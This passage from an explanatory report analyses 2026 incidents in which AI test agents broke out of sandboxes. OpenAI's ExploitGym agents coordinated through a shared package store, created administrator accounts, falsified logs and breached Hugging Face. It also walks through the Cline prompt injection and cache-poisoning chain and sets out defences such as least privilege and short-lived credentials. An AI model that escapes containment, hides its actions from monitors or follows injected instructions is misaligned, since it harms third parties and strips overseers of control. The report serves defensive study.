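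After that, the agents' access grew quickly. They were running commands on a production worker within 11.5 hours and had a key to the company's private network within 16. The company could replace stolen keys but not undo the copying of data. Agents began downloading private datasets the same morning, so the time to harm was a few hours at most. They downloaded the private source code about 44 hours after the first disclosure.

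Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one, and some technical records of search queries. They did not alter any public models or datasets. An attacker who wanted to sell data or hold the company to ransom could have done far more damage with the same access.

### Three separate delays

An owner can lose time before a signal appears, before anyone understands it, and before anyone stops the run. OpenAI's report lets readers separate these delays for three episodes.

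| Episode | First event | Signal at OpenAI | Understanding | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access in earlier runs | 26 May | Around the same time | July investigation | None recorded at the time |
| Takeover of the package store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 5 July |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | From 19 July |

In the first two episodes, warning signs appeared almost at once. The on-call staff who investigated the port scanning on 27 June traced it to ExploitGym agents and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they advised that the run did not have to stop. This changed only after the agents' heavy traffic brought down the store late on 4 July. The next day, investigators discovered that someone had gained administrator rights on it.

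Even then, the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response did not realize that agents were communicating with each other, although responders had described the message board eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

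Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough. On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then blocked the flaws it had found. The rebuilt store went online early on 6 July, and tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, an agent had reached the internet again. OpenAI had repaired the route, but the new agents had the same impossible tasks and were just as ready to look for another way out. Some ran on a model whose training had included the period when agents were using the first message board. OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests suspended until someone understood that behaviour.

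On 19 July, by contrast, responders began stopping ExploitGym runs before they had a full explanation. The alert arrived at 12:03 and the stop began at 17:37, when responders did not yet know that the agents had attacked another company. A company can therefore stop a run on a partial explanation, but in the five and a half hours before this stop, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a server beneath the package store. One agent also solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the stop began.

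The explanation took longer because each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had detected an attacker but didn't know who was running it, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but hadn't identified a victim. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and this match connected the two investigations.

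### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI, although exactly how long it took is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, places the detection "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the company locked the agents out on Monday 13 July, that would put the detection on Saturday, which hardly fits the disclosure's wording. Hugging Face therefore took between a few hours and about two and a half days to detect the intrusion.

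It probably mattered that the intrusion ran through a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on Thursday, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. A team that started work on Monday morning would have arrived after about 94% of them had taken place. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

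At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those that had been coordinating the others. This was the biggest drop in the attack, and it may not have been caused by either company's security team. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but did not establish the cause. The attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so the outcome is poor evidence of how well a weekend response would work against an attack at full strength.

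Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An owner who had to find, install and test such a model during an incident would lose some of the time saved.

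### The missing safeguards and the sources

These agents differed from the ones companies typically deploy. Besides switching off the filters, OpenAI ran them without its usual product instructions and without *auto-review*, which has a second model check risky tool calls. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, which OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards.

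OpenAI argues its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In a new test, its product instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. In preliminary trials, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it examined. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

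These claims are plausible, but they come from tests run after the event by a company that already knew what to look for. A reviewer that catches known attacks may also block a lot of ordinary work. When tens of thousands of agents run at once, even a low rate of intrusion can produce several intruders. One hundredth of 700 is still seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials and posted them for the others.

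The evidence also comes largely from the parties involved. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own delays. Wijk and colleagues were unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI's premises, but the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any important removals. Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of what its staff knew on 26 May or 27 June.

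There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and could have misled them. They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified some record of their actions, apparently as small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. Either way, an owner should keep the record of an agent's actions somewhere the agent cannot write to.

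### Slower discoveries at Anthropic and Google

Other test agents entered real systems in 2026, and their owners took longer to find out. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI case with incidents at Anthropic and Google. Its discovery dates rely on reports by Reuters and The Guardian, so they are less certain than the timeline above.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's initial review of 141,006 test sessions missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it only after examining sessions the review had left out, and Reuters reported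 the disclosure on 9 September.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations in May, during tests run by the security company Irregular. This test environment, too, had an internet connection it was not supposed to have. Google says the model stopped in all three cases and the organisations were notified, but the model stopped only after it had gained access. Irregular describes a notification in late July, and the public learned of the incidents in September. Google had at first decided against public disclosure because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

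| Incident | First access | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July | 11 to 13 July | Hours to two and a half days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, recognised by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| Gemini tests | May | By late July | Up to about three months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 prototype | January | After the first review, by 9 September | About six to eight months |

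The difference is probably due largely to how much the agents did. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server, scanned a network and carried out thousands of actions against a company that was watching its own systems. An agent that logs in once with a valid credential and then stops leaves little for a monitor to detect. The Anthropic case also shows a limit of searching old records, since the review could not find an incident in sessions it did not include.

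An agent in ordinary business use is more likely to resemble the quiet cases. If the building firm's agent found a key to a supplier's system and used it twice, it might be months before either company noticed. Limits that work even when nobody notices the misuse are therefore especially valuable.

### Least privilege, from shared computers to agents

The principle of least privilege, which gives every program and every user only the rights they need for their work, is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, included it among eight principles for shared computers because it limits the damage an accident or an attack can do.

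Two of their other principles are relevant here. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object and to be wary of relying on saved results of earlier checks. *Least common mechanism* means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, because anything they share can carry information from one to another. OpenAI's package store carried information this way, although its purpose was to deliver software.

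A program in 1975 followed steps that its author had written, so its owner could list the rights it needed. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so its rights are harder to list in advance, and owners are tempted to give it broad rights in case it needs them. Under least privilege, the agent will sometimes have to stop because it lacks a right it needs.

The first step for agents is to give each task its own identity. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the package store. When agents share a credential, the log cannot show which agent made a request, and revoking the credential cuts off all of them. With separate identities, software could block the agent that was scanning the network and let the others keep working.

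The second step is to limit what each identity may do. In May, the agents built their first message board without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential let them both read from and write to the store. An agent that only installs packages does not need write access. Narrow rights did limit one GPT-5.6 agent at Hugging Face. It obtained a production server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents found credentials with broader rights elsewhere.

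Network access needs its own limit, since a stolen key is useless if the agent cannot reach the service the key opens. The limit has to cover indirect routes too, because OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach a shared service that did. OpenAI has since restricted outbound traffic to approved destinations and placed separate controls around the sandbox and the wider network. For software packages, an owner could copy an approved set into the sandbox before the run and give the agent no connection to a live store. Some tasks will then fail because the agent cannot install packages the owner forgot to include.

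Software should also test the network limit regularly, because the Anthropic and Google cases both began with a missing limit. A small program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address every minute and raise an alarm if it succeeds. This needs very few resources and should cause few false alarms. It would probably have revealed both misconfigurations, but it might not have found the indirect route at OpenAI. Raftari also concludes that the owner must verify the boundary while the agent is running.

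Finally, the service that receives a request should check it every time, and more strictly than Railway did. It should verify that the task is still running, that the task needs this operation, and that the request comes from the machine that received the credential. Agents in the OpenAI test shared stolen credentials on their message board, and a credential that works from only one machine would have been no use to the others. However, every request then depends on the checking service, so if that service fails, either all the agents stop or their requests go unchecked.

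### What a 15-minute credential changes

A credential that expires limits the damage even if nobody notices the misuse. The number of calls is at most

calls = rate × min(remaining lifetime, detection time + response time).

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a minute with a credential that expires after 15 minutes. It can make 300 calls, no matter how late it is detected. The table compares this with a permanent credential, using two of the delays from OpenAI's timeline.

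| Time until someone begins to stop the agent | Calls with a permanent credential | Calls with a 15-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 200 | 200 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes, from the alert to the stop on 19 July | 6,680 | 300 |
| 8 days 13 hours, from the first disclosure on 11 July to the stop | About 246,000 | 300 |

If someone steals the credential at a random moment in its life, it will work for another seven and a half minutes on average, enough for 150 calls at 20 calls a minute. The access tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year, and one of those would allow about 10.5 million calls at the same rate.

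Expiry limits the number of calls but not the harm each one can do. The PocketOS deletion took a single call. At Hugging Face, confidential settings first came back three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file. If one call can destroy or reveal something important, the owner has to withhold permission to make it.

The 300-call limit also works only if the agent cannot renew its credential at will. An eight-hour job needs 32 credentials of 15 minutes each, and in unattended operation software has to issue them. If that software renews a credential for anyone who presents the old one, the agent gets another 300 calls with each renewal and has no limit on its total. The software should therefore check before each renewal that the task is still open and that no alarm has gone off. It should also run where the agent cannot change it.

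Short credential lifetimes can cause agents to lose work. A large file upload may have to start again if the agent's credential expires partway through. A longer-lasting credential for that upload alone would solve this without giving the agent an hour's access to everything else. Clock errors and brief outages can also interrupt a harmless job, and nobody will be there at night to restart it. The owner could avoid most of these failures by renewing credentials a few minutes early.

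### Other credentials and access left behind

Agents may get around these limits by finding credentials that belong to someone else. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that gave the agents a way in on 10 July came from a public dataset and belonged to users with no connection to the test. In two of the three Gemini cases, the model also used credentials it had found in public. Even strict limits on the credentials OpenAI or Google gave their own agents would not have covered these keys. If the owners had set the keys to expire quickly, many would probably have stopped working before an agent found them.

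Agents can also leave access behind for later use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. An agent with such a key can replace an expired credential at any time, so limiting credentials to 15 minutes offers no protection. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

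After an agent has gained administrator rights, the system's owner therefore has to replace every secret the agent could have read, including the keys that sign new credentials, and remove every account it created. Revoking one credential is not enough, and rebuilding the system from a clean copy is often safer than searching for each change. OpenAI reinstalled its compromised servers and began a full rebuild of the affected group. Barring ordinary agents from ever creating accounts or credentials would reduce this work, but only as long as no agent gains the rights to ignore the rule.

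The same incident is also evidence that the limits help. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials on 13 July, Wijk and colleagues saw several of the remaining agents lose access. One decided to wait for it to come back, and another reported on the message board that its credential no longer worked. OpenAI's repairs of early July also held for a time. Agents tried and failed to regain administrator rights on the rebuilt store on 9 July, and succeeded only on 13 July, a week after the rebuild.

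Narrow rights can also speed up detection, because an agent that tries to exceed them produces a refusal that software can record. With broad rights, the same request would receive an ordinary reply. On 6 July, the rebuilt package store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, 35 hours before the first successful attempt. Agents make many harmless requests that fail, so an alarm at every refusal would be useless in a test with tens of thousands of them. But an agent that only needs to install packages has little reason to keep trying outside addresses, so three such refusals could have been enough to justify suspending it.

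## Threats in combination: the tampered Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the open-source coding assistant Cline that installed a second program on users' computers. The attack probably began almost three weeks earlier with the title of a bug report. An AI agent read such titles and could run commands without approval. Its own permissions were limited, but it shared storage with a job that held the keys for publishing new versions.

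### From an issue title to a published package

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer new issues. The main accounts of what followed are *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, and *Post-mortem* (2026), by Saoud Rizwan of Cline.

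The software put each issue's title directly into the model's instructions, and the agent could run shell commands. An attacker could write a title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package. That package could include a script that would run during installation, before the model could inspect the code.

That code ran on a temporary machine that could read Cline's source code and write to its issues, but not change the source. But GitHub let the agent's job share a *cache*, a store of files kept to save time, with a job that published a test version of Cline every night. Nobody can overwrite a cached file, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, then save tampered files under the names the nightly job expected. GitHub used to delete files only once every 24 hours, which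 made this attack much harder. It dropped that delay on 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent.

At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load the tampered files and run the attacker's code, which could then copy the publishing tokens. These tokens also worked for ordinary releases. For example, npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary releases. Cline required a maintainer to approve ordinary releases, but only within its own release process, which anyone with a stolen token could bypass.

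Cline was not the only project with this kind of weakness. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a job that passed issue text to Google's Gemini model, then passed the model's output to a step with greater privileges. Google changed the job after the researchers reported the weakness.

### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

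Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of the project and with his own Anthropic account. Claude ran the installation command in every attempt. He did not tamper with Cline's cache or take its tokens. He based his case for the remaining steps on how GitHub's cache works and on his earlier use of Cacheract, a tool he wrote and published to demonstrate such attacks.

The attacker certainly had a working npm token on 17 February, but according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed how they got it. The best reconstruction is *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), by Michael Bargury, who searched GitHub's public archive with the help of an AI tool. He found that an account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first i, had opened an issue in Cline's repository on 28 January, with a title instructing Claude to install a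 package from the attacker's copy of the project. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes later and opened several more over the next three days.

The title called the helper "cline-agent-helper", the same name Khan had used in his own tests. Khan's test copy had been public, and its test issues had been visible from 2 January, so Bargury thinks the attacker probably learned the method there. Khan also found that Cline's nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Cacheract.

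These traces are consistent with one another, but none of them shows the theft itself. Bargury is highly confident that this account stole the token, though his report is inconsistent about whether he recovered the attacker's deleted script. He believes the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, but The Hacker News (2026) described the attacker's identity and aims as unclear.

### The clock from report to withdrawal

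| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent | – |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | 11 days |
| 28 January | An attacker opens the issue with injected instructions | 27 days |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes | 12 days |
| 10 February | An anonymous email to Khan claims that stolen tokens still work | 1 day |
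| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has revoked every token | 1 day |
| 17 February, 11:26 | The attacker publishes version 2.3.0 | 6 days |
| 17 February, 11:40 | An outside company's monitor flags the release | 14 minutes |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version | 7 hours 43 minutes |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as withdrawn | 7 minutes |

Cline did not answer Khan's private report for 39 days, despite two further emails and a message to its chief executive. The first fix then took half an hour, so the delay had little to do with technical difficulty. If Cline had removed the agent in the first three weeks of January, no agent would have read the attacker's issue.

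The fix was also incomplete because Cline deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its tokens on 9 February. It checked the result on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page omitted the exposed one. When Khan forwarded the anonymous warning the next day, Cline still believed the replacement was complete. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake in seconds, and software can run that test automatically. Cline now requires a check of the credential itself.

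The monitor belonged to StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against tampered software. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the tampering was detectable because a user account had published version 2.3.0 without a signed record of its origin. Earlier versions came from Cline's automated process and included that record. But the monitor could not withdraw the package, and it was 3:40 a.m. in California.

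### What 4,000 downloads installed

The tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, roughly the package's normal traffic for eight hours. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, by Plate (2026) of the security company Endor Labs, reports 418,545 downloads in the preceding 30 days, or about 4,700 per eight hours. If the tampered version was downloaded at a steady rate, only about 120 of the downloads came before the monitor's alert. Automated build systems probably made some of the 4,000 downloads, so the number of people affected is unknown.

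The attacker had added one script to the package, and it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Likhith considers this a dangerous choice because OpenClaw can run permanently in the background with access to the user's files and terminal. Plate points out that the script did not start OpenClaw's background service, and he compares the attack to a prank. His assessment better matches what the script did. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also rates the severity as low.

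The attacker could have put any command in that script, though, and it would have run with the rights of whoever installed the package. The potential damage was greater before 9 February, while the tokens for Cline's editor extension were still valid. Cline had recently announced 5 million installs, and many editors update their extensions automatically.

### Where the chain could have broken

| Link | Threat | Earliest signal | Safeguard that would have broken it |
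|---|---|---|---|
| A title makes the agent run a command | Prompt injection, then tool misuse | Khan's report of 1 January | An agent without a shell |
| The attacker's code tampers with the cache | Privilege escalation | More than 10 GB of new files in the cache, if anyone had measured it | No shared cache for release jobs |
| The nightly job exposes the tokens | Privilege escalation | Failed nightly jobs from 31 January | A separate package and token for test versions |
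| The attacker publishes 2.3.0 | Privilege escalation | The email of 10 February | Revoking the right token |
| Users' computers run the added script | Outside the five threats | The monitor's alert at 11:40 | Waiting two days before installing a new version |

This assumes the attacker took the route Khan described. The cache poisoning gave the attacker the rights of a more powerful job. Despite its name, it was not data poisoning in the sense used here, because it altered program files. Model drift was not involved.

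The first safeguard has few drawbacks because sorting issues rarely requires a shell. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. The agent could no longer run code to reproduce a bug, so a programmer would have to do that. Building without a cache adds a few minutes to each release.

Short-lived credentials alone would not have been enough. Cline already published through a system that issues them to its GitHub jobs, but Plate found that it had apparently also left publishing by permanent token enabled. Even without the permanent token, an attacker running code inside the nightly job could have published during that job. The package would then have carried a genuine record of origin, and two of the monitor's warning signs would have disappeared. Cline has since removed the permanent tokens, the cache in its release jobs and the agent.

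Users can apply the last safeguard themselves. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects any package version less than two days old, which would have covered the eight hours in this case. The check also delays urgent security fixes by two days unless someone makes an exception.

### How single-cause lists undercount

Two OSV entries cover the release. One, an advisory that rates its severity as low, leaves the type of weakness blank, and the other, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists only "Embedded Malicious Code". Both mention the compromised token, but neither mentions the agent or the injected title, so anyone counting prompt injections from these entries would miss this one.

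The description in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is better because it names the injection, the cache and the token. But the database also sorts incidents by fields such as main cause, timing and intent. Its page on one classification scheme, AI Incident Database's *MIT*, lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents, humans of 281 and something else of 8. The total is 988, the same as for timing and intent, so each incident has one value per field. The main cause field can therefore record only one cause for the Cline case, in which an attacker wrote the title, an agent followed it and a maintainer deleted the wrong token.

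Research collections have the same limitation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assigns causes to 253 agent incidents, and when two causes fit, the labelers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. In the Cline incident that would probably be the injected title, so the incident would not count towards excessive access. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) divides 150 failures among five categories whose counts add up to 150, so a failure that involved several parts of a system appears in only one category.

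Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 60 involve prompt injection and 70 involve excessive access, with 30 involving both. If labelers record those 30 only as injections, their list will have 60 injections and 40 cases of excessive access. It will omit 43% of the access problems and make injection look more common than excessive access. A company that set its priorities by this list would start with input filters when it should start with permissions.

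Single labels give totals that add up, and a fixed rule for choosing between causes makes the labels more consistent. But in a chain, there is often no good way to pick the main cause, because removing any necessary link would have prevented the harm. Recording every necessary cause is more useful. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) similarly suggests scoring the relevance of every category, instead of having models choose one category per scheme as they did in its pilot study.

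Regulators may ask for this detail anyway. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the EU's code of practice required companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and the factors that contributed to it. Even with a complete record, the probable theft in January and the release in February could count as one incident or two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the question of when an incident begins and ends. Better labels also can't show how common a problem is when many cases go unreported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation warns against using its reports to estimate total frequency.

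### The arithmetic of a chain

A long chain can look reassuring because every link has to succeed. If an attack has three links and each succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three succeed is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

This multiplication is valid only if success at one link leaves the chances at the others unchanged. The general rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

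If the attacker gains a credential at the second link that also opens the third, the last factor becomes 1 and the result rises to 9%. If success at the first link opens both of the others, the result rises to 30%, and the three safeguards protect no better than one would.

Cline's agent shared a cache with the nightly job, and the npm token for test versions could also publish ordinary releases. Khan estimated that an attacker who could run code in the agent's job could replace the cached files within minutes and then only had to wait for the nightly job to run. The failed nightly jobs suggest that the later steps took some trial and error, so their chance of success was probably high but below 100%.

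Safeguards that rely on the same model are also dependent, even if they share no credentials. Suppose the same model reads an invoice, proposes the payment and reviews it, and an attack gets past each of these steps 30% of the time on average. A quarter of attacks use wording that the model handles badly, and these succeed at each step 90% of the time. The rest succeed 10% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the chance of getting past all three steps is

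0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.183, or 18.3%.

That is almost seven times the figure for independent steps. Wording that misleads the model once is likely to mislead it again, so the second and third checks add little protection against the attacks that matter most.

Keeping progress after a failure also helps the attacker. If each attempt at a link has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who does this needs an average of 10 attempts at single links to complete the chain, compared with about 51 for one who has to start again after every failure. At Cline, the stolen token stayed valid until 17 February, so its holder could wait for a convenient moment.

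Dependence can also help the owner. If a failed attempt at the first link raises an alarm that cuts off the agent's access to everything else, the attacker may not get another try. The nightly failures at Cline could have served as that alarm if software had responded by suspending publication and revoking the tokens.

An owner can make safeguards less likely to fail together by choosing ones that fail for different reasons. The checking model in Claude Code's auto mode is partly independent of the agent because it never sees what the agent has read, but an ambiguous request from the user could still mislead both models. The building firm's bank key can pay only registered accounts, and this limit does not depend on any model's judgement as long as the agent has no credential that can edit the register.

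## Automatic containment when no person can respond in time

At Cline, an outside monitor flagged the tampered release after 14 minutes, but nobody withdrew it for nearly eight more hours. When nobody can respond in time, software has to contain the damage. It can act within seconds, but it may stop harmless work, and some damage is beyond repair by the time it acts.

### How long people take to respond

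Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for other organisations and measures *dwell time*, which is how long an intruder has been in a system before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, up from 43%.

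These figures draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but they cover only break-ins that Mandiant investigated. Mandiant also sells help with break-ins, so it benefits if slow detection worries its customers. IBM, which also sells security products, surveyed 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Alston Privacy (2026). They took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A few very long breaches raise an average much more than a median, which may explain part of the gap between the two companies' figures.

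Attackers have become faster. One criminal group often breaks in and hands its access to another, which does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance.

Most of these intruders were hiding, and an owner can watch their own agent much more closely. But even though Crane raised the alarm quickly at PocketOS, the nine-second deletion had finished long before.

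### Containment inside the agent's loop

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), short for Agent Incident Response, describes software that lets an agent respond to its own incidents. The owner writes rules in ordinary language, and each rule specifies a tool that triggers it, a condition that counts as an incident, and a repair.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file that lists the computer's user accounts into an ordinary working folder, where other people may be able to read it. AIR then goes through four steps:

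1. *Detection.* The agent made the copy with its Python tool, which triggers a rule about sensitive files. The agent's model inspects the folder and the recent history, and concludes that a sensitive file is now in an unprotected place.
2. *Containment.* The agent deletes the copy.
3. *Recovery.* The agent checks the folder for other exposed files. AIR then ends the original task.
4. *Eradication.* The model writes a new rule against copying files from system folders into users' folders. From then on, the software compares the agent's plans with this rule and blocks any that match before they run.

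AIR checks each step after it finishes, and the agent waits for the check before continuing. This limits harm that builds up over several steps. The refund agent described earlier could make one wrong refund instead of 66, provided the check recognised it. At PocketOS, however, the check would have started only after the volume was gone.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote code, one controlled a simulated household robot and one used a web browser. The table adds up their results across all types of risk.

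| | Coding agent | Household robot | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of 122 repairable ones | 134 | 43 |
| Incidents for which the new rule prevented a repeat | 535 | 138 | 43 |
| Check time | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Response time (containment and recovery) | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
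| Eradication time | 49 seconds | 94 seconds | 36 seconds |

Detection and repair together took between 17 and 38 seconds, far less than a human team would need. However, the researchers classed 445 of the coding agent's 567 incidents as irreversible, including those where it posted sensitive files online. In these cases, AIR could only try to prevent the next incident.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, some of which closely resembled the risky ones, such as having the robot put a potato rather than a fork in the microwave. This evidence is limited because the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for other reasons, and the coding agent was not tested on harmless tasks. Even a system with a 3.5% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 85 tasks. At that rate, an agent running 1,000 harmless tasks a night would needlessly abandon about 35.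 The checks also made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

The researchers wrote the rules knowing which risks the tests contained, an advantage an owner facing an unfamiliar fault would lack. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of its repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

### Repairing damage that no rule describes

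Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied repairs that don't rely on a prepared rule for each incident. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew up eight criteria from the answers, including speed, thoroughness and whether the repair does new harm. Raters then used the criteria to judge 1,130 pairs of plans, and generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones.

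The researchers also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop where an agent has already done harm. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private details in a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's channel. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted the message, checked who still had access to the file, posted it in the right channel and told the people concerned, but it could not undo the disclosure to any colleagues who had already read it.

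For each task, Claude proposed 10 recovery plans and a second model chose one. When the second model was trained on the raters' judgements, people preferred the resulting repair to the ordinary agent's an estimated 67% of the time. When it was only given the eight criteria as written instructions, the figure was 61%. These percentages measure preference, not how often a repair succeeded. The agent was also told at the start of each task what had gone wrong, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

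The raters often disagreed about which plan was better. Li and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.15, which corresponds to agreement on about 58% of pairs if two people would agree on half of them by chance. An agent that has to choose a repair when it cannot reach its owner therefore cannot count on the owner approving the choice.

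Repairs are safer when the owner writes them down beforehand. When Xiao and colleagues removed the repair instructions from AIR's rules and let the agents improvise, the repair success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. The improvised repairs also took about 30% longer.

### The action envelope

When nobody will be available to approve an action, a person can decide in advance whether to allow it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the term *action envelope* for a set of actions that software may take at machine speed within limits set by a named person. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and somebody reviews a sample of them afterwards. The software must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take one that cannot wait.

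The building firm could authorise the following responses to a suspicious payment:

| Automatic response | How the firm reverses it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside one invoice | Return it to the queue | One supplier waits a day |
| Hold all payments until 9 a.m. | Release them | Every supplier waits |
| Quarantine the agent's recent notes | Put them back | Some invoices lack supplier details |

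Deleting the suspicious notes would be outside the envelope, because the firm might not get them back.

Ghanem would let an agent run with no supervision only if software can undo its actions quickly, a mistake would do little harm, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence over the inputs. The building firm's agent reads email from strangers, so it fails the last condition even if it only sorts invoices. Ghanem allows more when a person can step in while the agent is working. Nobody can do that overnight, but a simple program outside the agent could stop it when it crosses a fixed limit.

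An independent check has to fail on different cases from the agent. Ghanem proposes to measure this with a ratio:

ρ = share of actions that are harmful and escape the check / (share that are harmful × the check's miss rate on harmful actions from another source).

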